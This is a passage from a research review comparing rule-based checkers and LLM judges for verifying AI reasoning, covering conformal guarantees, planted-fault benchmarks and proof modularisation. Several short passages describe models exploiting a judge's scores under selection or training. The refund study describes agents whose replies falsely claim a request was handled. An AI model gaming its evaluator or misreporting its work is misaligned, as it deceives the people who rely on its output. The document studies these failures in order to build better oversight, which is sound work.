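*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an early use by Mohri and Hashimoto, who split a model's answer into claims and delete the ones with low scores. For each labelled answer, they find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, they would use the 90th smallest of these thresholds. A new answer's threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so the 90th is high enough at least 90% of the time.

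Judging claims separately works better for a biography than for a derivation because, as *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a claim can be correct locally but invalid because of an earlier step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by using a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeping each claim together with the claims that support it. The method's guarantee assumes that the graphs are valid, but GPT-4o generates them, so the method can't ensure that they are.

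Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, avoid the graph by keeping only the beginning of a solution. Their method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and keeps every step before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. It counts a failure if the part it keeps contains a wrong step. Given *n* labelled solutions, it uses the highest threshold for which:

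(1 + number of failures) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled solutions and a 5% target, the threshold can allow at most four failures. If a new solution also fails at that threshold, it is one of at most five failures among 100. If the solutions are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most 5%. A 5% target needs at least 19 labelled solutions, even if none of them fail.

In one example, a solution to a word problem about trading cards added 14 new cards to the total but did not subtract eight lost ones. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP discarded it and everything after it. The last four steps, including the wrong final answer, scored below 0.05. A filter that applied the same threshold to each step separately would have kept them.

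In an arithmetic example, correct steps had risk scores as high as 0.959. CROP still kept them because its threshold, which was calibrated on labelled solutions, was 0.995.

At a 5% target on grade-school problems, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps, compared with 77.9% for a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions. The uncertainty in these averages is about as large as the difference between them. On average, CROP also stopped closer to the labelled first error.

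The guarantee holds on average over all solutions and counts an empty result as a success. If 900 easy solutions fail 1% of the time and 100 hard ones fail 41% of the time, the overall failure rate is 5%. Someone who uses the method only on hard problems would see a much higher failure rate. The user must also fix the scoring method before looking at the labelled solutions that set the threshold.

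### Valid certificates that are usually wrong

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studies a stricter guarantee, that at most a chosen share of the accepted solutions will have wrong answers. Suppose the limit is 10% and the user wants 90% confidence. If one threshold is chosen in advance and every labelled solution scoring above it is correct, there must be at least 22 of them, because with a true error rate of 10%, the chance of 22 correct solutions in a row is just under 10%. Testing 20 possible thresholds raises the minimum to 51, because the 10% chance of being wrong has to cover all of them. Any error among the labelled solutions above the threshold raises it further.

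Balaji tested this on grade-school problems with seven open models, using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model. The target error rate was three quarters of the model's usual rate. For 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of trials. An improved procedure raised the average share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16%.

Refusing to issue a certificate never counts as a failure, so a procedure that rarely issues one can easily meet the guarantee. In one simulation, the standard procedure issued certificates in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those were wrong. The failure rate over all trials was still only about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. Most of the wrong certificates exceeded the target error rate only slightly, but a user still needs to know how often the procedure issues a certificate and how often the issued ones are wrong.

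### Trading misses against false alarms

The methods so far choose a threshold for an existing score, whereas *Verify to Amplify* considers a checker that is still learning. The checker guesses the first wrong step in each solution, and an expert then reveals the right position. A late guess is a miss, and an early one is a false alarm.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible checkers, each rejecting a different type of step, and only one of them is right. A learner that is not allowed to miss any errors has to flag every type it hasn't yet ruled out, so it could raise 1,023 false alarms before it finds the right checker. A learner that is allowed to miss one error can accept every step until it misses one, and the type of step it missed identifies the right checker.

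This is an extreme case, but the paper also gives limits for any set of checkers. For 1,024 checkers, they work out as follows.

| Misses allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds that the best learner can be forced to make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Some sets of checkers are easier to learn than others. For each set, the paper defines a quantity that equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. It proves a similar result when each miss and each false alarm carries a fixed penalty, as in the threshold rule.

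A strict limit on misses can still make sense when the checker guides a model as it writes, because a false alarm leads to another attempt, while a miss leaves an error that later steps build on. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a correct 30-step solution only about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect checker and up to five attempts at each step, the figure rises to about 99%.

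The theory doesn't require new solutions to resemble earlier ones, so it covers a model that changes its output in response to the checker. But it assumes that one of the possible checkers is perfect and that the expert always gives the right answer. Disputed labels like those in the physics study don't fit these assumptions.

### When calibration breaks

Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a judge is calibrated on material where 20% of the steps are wrong, and a developer then uses it on material where only 2% are wrong. The odds of an error fall from 1:4 to 1:49, a factor of about 12. If the judge still scores wrong steps and correct steps as it did before, a stated probability of 50% should now be about 7.5%. A developer who knows the new base rate can make this correction without labelling more steps.

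The change is often more complicated. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge of final answers on maths problems of mixed difficulty, then used it on problems that a small model mostly failed. It gave the answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Before any adjustment, coding answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 74% of the time. A model that reads code without running it can easily overlook a rare input that makes the program fail. The adjustment learned from maths left an ECE of 0.142 on code. Using 100 labelled coding answers reduced this to 0.090, still well above the error on maths.

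Guarantees based on exchangeability have the same weakness. When Balaji moved certificates to a different benchmark, the error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

Mistakes in the labels matter most when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong and annotators randomly mislabel 3% of all steps, they will mark about 49 steps as wrong. A judge calibrated to those labels will estimate an average risk more than twice the true one. CROP's guarantee also refers to the labels, so it can't correct for annotators who consistently overlook a certain kind of error.

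Choosing solutions by a judge's score can favour those the judge has wrongly scored highly. Suppose a judge gives 2% of wrong solutions a score above 0.9. If a model makes 32 independent attempts at a question and all are wrong, the chance that at least one scores above 0.9 is 48%. Keeping only the highest-scoring attempt therefore makes such mistakes far more common than the 2% rate suggests. In Balaji's experiments, choosing the best of 32 solutions raised the error rate among accepted solutions to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target in three of the four combinations that still produced certificates.

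Training a model on a judge's scores creates similar pressure, though it doesn't always cause a failure. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model for 100 rounds on their judge's probabilities, and the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. That was a single run on maths with a judge much larger than the model in training. The answer matcher in Huang and colleagues' experiment collapsed only after about 450 rounds, so a longer run might have ended differently. Developers can check for such a failure by regularly labelling a fresh sample of the highest-scoring solutions.

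## Rules and judges tested on the same errors

Most of the studies tested either rules or judges, so their figures describe different errors and can't show which approach finds more. Three 2026 studies each tested both on the same material: refund requests to a customer-support agent, claims in machine-learning papers, and statements about chemistry. The researchers planted the errors in the first two studies, while the models made the errors themselves in the third.

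### Refund requests with planted faults

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with seven tools, including ones for looking up orders and issuing refunds. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order is eligible. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and in both cases reply to the customer. The refund tool works even if the agent skips the eligibility check, so a run can break the procedure and still refund the right amount.

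A scripted agent that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program made each of the 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in one of the agent's runs and replaying the result, so the type and position of every fault are known exactly.

Eight rules check, for example, that each refund follows a passed eligibility check and that every product code the agent uses appeared earlier in the run. Mohammadi also gave the runs and the written procedure to two LLM judges, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, and told them to check each step. The table shows the share of runs that each detector flagged.

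| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Eight rules | 14B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% | 96% | 100% |
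| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| All faulty runs | 66.7% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rules' 66.7% detection rate follows from the test's design, because they cover four of the six fault types and Mohammadi planted 50 faults of each type. With a different mix, the same rules could have caught anywhere from none to all of the faults. The design also ensures that they raise no false alarms, because the scripted agent satisfies every rule.

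The 14B judge's lack of false alarms is more informative, since nobody built the clean runs to satisfy it. But 100 clean runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would cut precision to about 55% if only 5% of runs were faulty.

This judge also missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, although the procedure says that the reply may assert only what the agent has established. The program used four different sentences for these promises. The judge caught the promise of a voucher all eight times but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run the reply claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found that each followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts tripled the cost and didn't help, because in most of the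 missed cases none of the three verdicts flagged the promise.

Both judges are small models from 2024, and the result on promises depends on only four sentences. Newer models may well do better.

### Why recall alone misleads

By recall alone, the 8B judge would be the best detector in the table, even though it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

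Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For example, a judge that flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and 30 of their 50 originals has a recall of 80% but a Δ of only 0.20. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose flags have nothing to do with the planted faults scores about 0. The 14B judge scored 0.83, the rules 0.60 and the 8B judge −0.01. (These figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 clean runs.)

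The measure is most useful for the judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so for those faults this judge received the same text for the faulty run and the original, and its Δ was zero. Its recall on those four types still ranged from 34% to 76%.

That range reflects which kinds of reply the faults were in, because the judge flagged some kinds more than others. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that gave a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs that escalated the case because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Fault types that can occur only when a refund is due therefore had the highest recall. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompts but a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to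 between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still zero.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same measure to six judges, using 416 errors planted in the work of agents that read and update medical records. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the clean runs, and their Δ was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the records system's responses, Δ rose to about 0.8 and false alarms fell to 7%.

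Narrow instructions can also limit what a judge finds, much as a short list of rules limits a program. In a further test, Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69, and the judge flagged only 6 of the 50 runs that looked up the order twice.

### Adding a ninth rule

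After seeing which faults the first eight rules missed, Mohammadi wrote a ninth that requires the agent to take the same actions as the scripted agent, in the same order. It caught all 50 runs with the repeated lookup and raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

Mohammadi also had a language model handle 60 refund requests without a script or planted faults. The original rules, with a check on the outcome, passed 47 of these runs, but the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47. Ten of the 27 broke it only by repeating an action, such as escalating the same case twice. The other 17 escalated without checking eligibility. These are harder to classify because the procedure requires that check before any money moves, and escalating a case doesn't move money. The ninth rule describes only one correct way of working, a weakness it shares with the rule for the pen problem that rejected multiplying 12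 by $2.70.

The 14B judge also did worse on these runs. The original checks flagged 13 of the 60 runs, all for stopping too early, and the judge caught six of those 13. In the same session, it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted early stops end with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which openly leaves the case unresolved. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had dealt with the request.

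Although there were only thirteen runs, the gap is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain it. The results can't show how many natural faults the rules missed, because most of the labels came from the rules. Neither the rules nor the outcome check can detect a wrong tool or an invented promise.

### Claims checked against results tables

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATEST, a program that checks claims in research papers against the papers' own results tables. In the study, AI agents first wrote declarations telling the program what to check. For a claim that one method beats another on four datasets, the declaration names the cells to compare, the datasets covered and the direction of the comparison. The program then compares the numbers, allowing for rounding.

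The researchers planted 553 faults in tables from two papers, by swapping two numbers or shifting one until a claimed comparison reversed. The program and two LLM judges received the same numbers and the same statement of what had to hold. Both judges used the model gpt-6-luna, and one could also call a calculator. Some faults produced identical inputs, so there were 504 distinct cases.

| | ARATEST | Judge | Judge with calculator |
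|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 553 (100%) | 342 (62%) | 319 (58%) |
| Cases with the right verdict | 504 (100%) | 458 (91%) | 385 (76%) |
| False alarms on 19 valid cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program's perfect score is unsurprising because every planted fault reverses a comparison between two numbers, and the program computes such comparisons. The program also reads tables with the same code as the software that produced the correct labels. The test shows that ARATEST works as intended on this kind of fault, provided the declaration is right.

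The judges' scores in the first row are lower partly because of how they were marked. To be credited with finding a planted fault, a judge had to cite a comparison that the fault affected, with the correct numbers. But for 265 of the faults, the original table already contradicted the claim somewhere else, so a judge could correctly reject the claim and still be marked as missing the fault. The judge without a calculator was marked as missing 211 faults, but in 127 of those cases it had rejected the claim for another valid reason.

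In the second row, the judges get credit for those verdicts. But the claim was false in 485 of the 504 cases, so a program that rejected every claim would be right 96% of the time, more often than either judge.

Some of the judges' errors were still real. In one case, a judge accepted a claim that could be true only if 84.75 were greater than 84.77. The judges were also inconsistent. The one without a calculator attempted each case five times and gave the same verdict every time in only 396 of the 504 cases. The judge with the calculator scored lower, but this is weak evidence about the effect of calculators, because that judge used the tool in only 44 cases and then exceeded a limit on input length in 37 of them.

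ARATEST covered much less when He, Liu and Chen applied it to 243 claims from existing papers and research tasks, without planting any faults. It reached a verdict on 40 (16%). The share may be lower for new papers, because the researchers designed the rules while looking at these claims.

It found contradictions in eight of the 40. Four came from the original sources, including two numerical errors that the papers' authors confirmed. In one, a method's stated training speedup over another was 8.4 times, but the times in the paper's table (5,128.3 and 592.1) give a ratio of 8.66, which a reader would notice only by doing the division. The other four arose when software converted the papers into a structured format, for example by swapping two column headings. The researchers didn't run the judges on these 243 claims, so the comparison between the two approaches covers only planted faults.

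### Chemistry statements checked against databases

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used errors that models had made on their own. They gave 528 prompts about compounds and crystals to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Their checker extracted each formula or value from the text and compared it with databases such as PubChem. A frontier reasoning model judged the same statements without tools.

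| Type of statement | Checker's precision | Checker's recall | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Formation energy | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Space group (a crystal's type of symmetry) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

On molecular formulas, the rule-based checker caught more errors than the judge and raised more false alarms. People often assume the opposite, that rules miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. The models gave 451 formulas that the software could read, and 98 were wrong. At the rates in the table, the checker would catch about 90 of the 98 and raise about 87 false alarms. The judge would catch about 70 and raise about 11.

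Comparing a formula with a database record is an exact test, so the false alarms probably come from an earlier stage, when the software matches each formula to the nearest compound name in the text. This can easily go wrong in a sentence that mentions two compounds.

The reference can also be wrong. An early version of the checker flagged 116 statements about band gaps, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. In 107 of them, the model had correctly given a measured value, while the database contained a calculated one, which is typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Polat and colleagues solved this by accepting either kind of value, but someone had to notice the problem first. The answer checkers that rejected correct answers in unfamiliar notation failed in a similar way.

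The checker's high recall on formulas depends heavily on its databases. The models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% of formulas wrong for the most recent ones. A judge without tools relies on memory, which is probably weakest on the same compounds. The checker's databases also supplied the study's reference answers. The comparison therefore partly measures the effect of access to PubChem, and a judge that could search PubChem might do much better.

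The results for space groups are less certain because only 16 errors were of this type. The checker caught 11 and the judge caught 6. With so few errors among several hundred statements, even a modest rate of false alarms gives low precision.

The checker had the lowest recall of the methods tested on formation energies. Polat and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting the values. Another method, which flagged a value when eight attempts by the same model disagreed, had a recall of 0.67 but a precision of only 0.36.

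Half of the formulas from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, were wrong, but in use the checker caught almost none of the errors because the model wrote the formulas with subscript characters that the software couldn't read. For the four main models, recall also fell to 0.82 on formulas and 0.19 on formation energies when the checker was part of a system that corrected their answers.

### Planted faults and real ones

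For about fifty years, software engineers have planted bugs to test their tools, and they have long debated whether such bugs resemble real ones. The same doubt applies to the refund and ARATEST studies.

Other evidence suggests that planted errors are easier for models to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians had curated. Each constructed note contained exactly one planted error, whereas real notes often have several. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested systems that review scientific papers, and all did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions a language model had inserted.

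*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) offers indirect support. Models trained on planted reasoning errors learned to correct those errors but not their own, even though the planted errors covered the overall range of real ones. The experiment measured correction, which is harder than detection.

Recall figures for judges on planted faults are therefore probably too high. For rules, the larger risk is that the clean material is too tidy. The ninth refund rule raised no false alarms on runs from a single script, but when a model was in control, it flagged more than half of the runs that the original checks had passed. Ghafouri counted a run as clean only if it passed a strict rule checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any clean run.

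Planted faults are still better for testing whether a judge responds to a fault at all, because each one has a clean original for comparison. The chemistry errors have no clean originals, so nobody can calculate Δ for them.

In all three studies, the rules found most of the errors they were written to find, as long as the program could read the relevant text. Their recall on those errors was usually at least as high as the judge's, with formation energy the only exception. The rules found no errors outside their scope, such as the invented promises.

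False alarms from rules were rare only in the two studies with planted faults, where the clean material either satisfied the rules by design or consisted of just 19 cases. When models wrote formulas freely, about half of the checker's flags were wrong.

The studies also disagree about which approach finds more errors overall. In Mohammadi's test on refunds, the 14B judge beat the eight rules because a third of the planted faults lay outside them. In He, Liu and Chen's test, ARATEST beat its judges on a set of faults that all lay within its scope. A different mix of planted faults could have reversed either result.

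## Using rules and judges together

Rules and judges tend to miss different errors, so using both could catch more than either alone. Developers combine them in three main ways: rules check the steps they cover and a judge checks the rest, rules set the structure of an argument while a judge assesses its content, or rules label the examples that a judge learns from.

### Rules first, then a judge

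Suppose a developer has 1,000 steps to check, of which 40 are wrong. A judge with 80% recall that flags 5% of correct steps will find 32 of the errors and raise 48 false alarms.

Now suppose a set of rules correctly settles 400 of the steps, including 15 of the wrong ones. The judge checks only the other 600. It finds 20 of the 25 errors there and wrongly flags about 29 of the 575 correct steps. The table compares this with rules that make mistakes on their 400 steps.

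| Arrangement | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Perfect rules, then judge | 35 | 29 | 55% |
| Rules with 80% recall and 2% false alarms, then judge | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Rules with 60% recall and 5% false alarms, then judge | 29 | 48 | 38% |

Perfect rules catch only three more errors, but they remove 19 false alarms because they clear 385 correct steps that the judge might have flagged. They also avoid 400 calls to the judge. With the rules in the last row, the system finds fewer errors than the judge alone would, with the same number of false alarms. Real rules can be this bad. The chemistry checker that Polat and colleagues tested flagged about a quarter of the correct molecular formulas, while the judge flagged about 3%.

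The example assumes that the judge is equally good on both groups of steps, but He and colleagues found that most detectors were best at spotting calculation errors, which rules can also catch. If the judge alone finds 14 of the 15 errors in the first group and 18 of the 25 in the second, its total is still 32, and adding rules that catch every error in the first group raises the total only to 33.

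It also assumes that a step which passes the rules is correct. Recalculation passes "taking 10% off $6 leaves $5.40" in variant (b), although the step discounts the wrong amount. Suppose five of the 25 remaining errors are in steps like this one, where the arithmetic is right. If the developer treats a pass as final, the rules and the judge together find 31 errors, fewer than the judge alone, with 29 false alarms. If the judge also checks every step that the rules pass, they find 35 errors, but false alarms go back up to 48. Finding those four extra errors is worth the 19 extra false alarms if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

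Answer matching needs the opposite arrangement, because a matching rule's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. Huang and colleagues therefore sent only the rejected answers to a model. Before putting rules and a judge in sequence, a developer needs to know whether each rule's acceptances or its rejections are more reliable.

### Rewriting a proof as modules

Few rules can read an ordinary written proof. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, researchers at Stanford University keep the layout of a formal proof but not its language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, all in ordinary mathematical English. A program checks only that the rewrite follows the required format, and models do everything else:

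1. One call to a model writes the modules, with instructions not to repair, strengthen or omit anything. Further calls compare each module with the original proof and ask for a new version if they find a discrepancy, up to three versions in all.
2. A separate call judges each module. It sees the module's premises, including any that the module inherits from the larger result it belongs to, and may assume that the other results the module cites are true.
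3. A model called the calibrator compares the objections with the original proof and decides which ones count, using whatever level of strictness the user describes.
4. The process runs several times, and the proof passes only if no run objects.

The calibrator applies a standard, so an author checking a paper before publication could ask it to report small ambiguities that a competition marker would ignore. Despite its name, it doesn't produce calibrated probabilities.

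In the pen problem, the module for step 2 of variant (b) would list the shop's offer as a premise. Its argument would take 10% off $6, and its conclusion would be that the extra pens cost $5.40 after the discount. A judge should find the misreading easier to spot with the words "any order of more than 10 pens" next to that argument.

One example in the paper comes from a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten version, the early result appears beside the lemma that misuses it, and the judge rejected the lemma.

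Judging one module at a time also keeps each check short, however long the proof is, if the modules are short and don't nest deeply. This should help because models often do worse on longer inputs, as judges did in DeltaBench.

### Results on competition and research proofs

The researchers compared this method with a plain judge that read the original proof in one go. Both used GPT-5.4 mini on the first two benchmarks and GPT-5.5 on the third.

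| Benchmark | Labelled errors | Runs | Recall, plain judge | Recall, modules | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-level solutions) | 780 wrong steps | 8 | About 90% | About 90% | Higher with modules |
| ArxivMathGradingBench (100 research papers) | 109 | 8 | Roughly 60% | Roughly 60%, but higher than the judge | Low for both, higher with modules |
| FirstProofGradingBench (16 research-level proofs) | 24 | 1 | 54% | 66% | 76% for the judge, 77% with modules |

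On Hard2Verify, the modules reduced the number of correct steps flagged per solution by 28%. The paper plots precision but doesn't give the numbers. If the plain judge's precision were 70%, this reduction would raise it to about 76% at the same recall. The advantage was less clear for whole solutions, because the method identified more of the faulty ones but its precision wasn't consistently higher.

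The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the comparison between the modules and the original, the method did slightly worse and cost about a quarter less. When a single call judged the whole rewritten proof, it still did better than the plain judge, so the rewriting helps even without separate checks. Separate checks without the rewriting were much less useful. Judging each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view, took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the plain judge's single-call recall.

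The method did worse than the plain judge when the calibrator did not assess the objections itself. The calibrator normally dismisses objections to faults that the rewriting introduced, and it can add errors that the module checks missed. It also has to mark later steps that build on an error, because Hard2Verify counts those as wrong, whereas each module check assumes that the results it cites are true. Some of the drop may therefore come from Hard2Verify's labelling rule.

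ArxivMathGradingBench uses mathematics papers whose authors posted a corrected version and named the faulty result. In one note, an author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that the main result may not be true. The detectors read the version from before the correction. With eight runs each, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. The labels include only the mistakes that authors disclosed, so some of those objections may be correct, and the measured precision is a lower bound. The measured recall may be too high, since a detector gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason is wrong.

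FirstProofGradingBench also tests the reason. It uses AI systems' attempts at problems that mathematicians had met in their own research, with reports by two or three expert referees on each attempt. The researchers kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, which makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the disputed cases. Recall of 66% and 54% on 24 errors means about 16 errors found versus 13. This gap of three errors is weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as the results on the other two benchmarks.

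### Giving programs more of the work

VeryTrace has the same basic design but lets programs check much more than the format. Zhong and colleagues translate each step of a solution into a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or the final conclusion. A program reruns the calculations, checks the order of the claims and tests any condition that the translator could write as an expression. In a task where a robot crosses a grid, for instance, "never enter square (2, 3)" becomes an expression that the program tests after every move.

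A deduction step has to name its premises and a rule of inference, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". A model then checks only whether the claim follows from those premises by that rule. The list of rules is short, so it includes a general "direct deduction" for steps that fit none of the others. Models also check the assumptions, the final conclusion and any conditions still expressed in words.

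If a check fails, the solving model receives the location and type of the error and tries again, up to five times. To measure what the programs contribute, Zhong and colleagues replaced the program checks on calculations and conditions with model checks. The table shows how often the solving model succeeded after this change, and the share of calculation checks that programs handled in the full system.

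| Task | Calculation checks done by program | Success with program checks | Success with model checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 maths problems | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small grid | 62.3% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot planning, medium grid | 66.0% | 91% | 84% |
| Robot planning, large grid | 71.2% | 82% | 77% |
| Family relationships in stories | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The program checks seem to help on maths and on the larger grids, but the evidence is weak. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and the gap is only two of them. Each grid size had 100 trials, and chance could explain those differences too. The success rate also depends on how well the model repairs its mistakes, so it measures detection only indirectly.

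In a direct test on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace passed 9.7% of the faulty solutions and flagged 11.4% of the correct ones, giving a precision of 89.5%. About half of the solutions in the test were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 29%.

The two methods suit different material. A program can rerun a robot's moves, but there is little it can compute in a story about a family member or a proof about abstract sets. Pseudo-formalisation relies entirely on models to judge the content, so it can cover mathematics that is hard to write as code, but a pass means only that a model found the module acceptable.

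### Training judges on labels from formal tools

A formal tool can also help train a detector that doesn't use the tool itself, because it can quickly and exactly label training steps that are already in formal logic. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) used feedback from Lean's compiler to label the first error in formal code and trained a model on those labels. Later studies have tested whether such training helps with reasoning in ordinary language.

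*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoVer. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote step-by-step solutions in formal notation. Z3 labelled 20,000 steps from logic puzzles, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, labelled another 20,000 from proofs about grade-school word problems. Half of the steps in each group were wrong.

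The labels cover the inference as well as the conclusion. Suppose a puzzle states that orders of more than ten pens get a discount, that discounted orders cost less than $3 per pen, and that this order has more than ten pens. One step establishes that the order gets a discount. The next concludes that it costs less than $3 per pen, but cites only the rule about orders of more than ten. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from that rule, so Z3 would label the step as wrong.

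Kamoi and colleagues then trained the same two models to label steps as correct or incorrect, and tested them on ordinary-language solutions. The ProcessBench row shows how well the model ranks wrong steps below correct ones. It uses the same scale as the CRV results, where guessing scores 50. The other rows show how often the model picked a correct answer from seven solutions.

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
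|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking steps on ProcessBench | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Choosing solutions: logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Choosing solutions: maths | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Choosing solutions: whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Choosing solutions: timetables, tracking objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The training clearly transferred to finding wrong steps in ordinary maths solutions. The gains in choosing solutions were smaller and less consistent, and for Qwen only the average gain in maths was statistically significant. With a newer and stronger model, Qwen 3 4B, the average over five tests rose only from 86.5 to 87.2, and the score on grade-school maths fell.

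Two examples show what the models learned. In a timetable puzzle, Sarah was at the office from 11am to 2pm, but a solution concluded that she could have visited an art show only during those hours. Training correctly lowered that step's score from 0.94 to 0.06. In a maths problem, a solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, and training lowered that step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make a judge too strict. When choosing between solutions, they rate each one by its lowest-scoring step, so one rounded number could keep a correct solution from being chosen.

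*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a trained step scorer predicts whether a step is correct, whereas a program checks it. Even if every label used to train the scorer was exact and correct, the scorer is still a judge, and a model in training could learn to exploit it.

### Planting errors with a prover's help

FoVer uses mistakes that models made in formal notation. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert mistakes instead. They start with a correct chain of formal steps and corrupt one step. A symbolic prover recalculates the later steps as if the corrupted step were true, so the solution stays coherent after its first error. For most types of error, the prover also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A model then translates the correct and faulty chains into English.

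In one chain, a fictional character named London either grew up far from any coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. The chain has already established that London did not grow up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The faulty version concludes that London did not learn to do so.

Chi and Wang trained step scorers on 20,000 such examples. When the scorers chose the best of eight solutions to logic problems, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen 2.5 7B. These results need some caution. On the timetable questions, the paper reports that Llama's eight attempts included a right answer 60.4% of the time, but that the most common answer was right 72.0% of the time. Both figures can't be correct if they describe the same attempts, because the most common answer is always one of the eight.

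Transfer to maths was weak. The Llama scorer's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still far below the 78.3 that a specialised maths model had reached by 2025. These scores aren't directly comparable with FoVer's ProcessBench results, which measure ranking instead of the location of the first error.

The choice of planted errors may be part of the reason. In just over half of the examples, the error is a confusion between "and", "or" and "exactly one of", which is unlikely to be the main kind of mistake in a maths solution. Some of the others wouldn't count as errors under every labelling rule. About 6% repeat a conclusion already established, and another 4% use a fact before stating it. In the paper's example of the second kind, the missing fact follows from the earlier steps, so the solution has only skipped a line. Yeadon and colleagues'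 rules would allow that in a physics solution, but a scorer trained on these labels would learn to flag it.

### When the stages share a mistake

Combining detectors helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 8 of 40 errors. If their misses are independent, only one or two of the 40 will get past both. If they miss the same eight, the second detector catches no additional errors.

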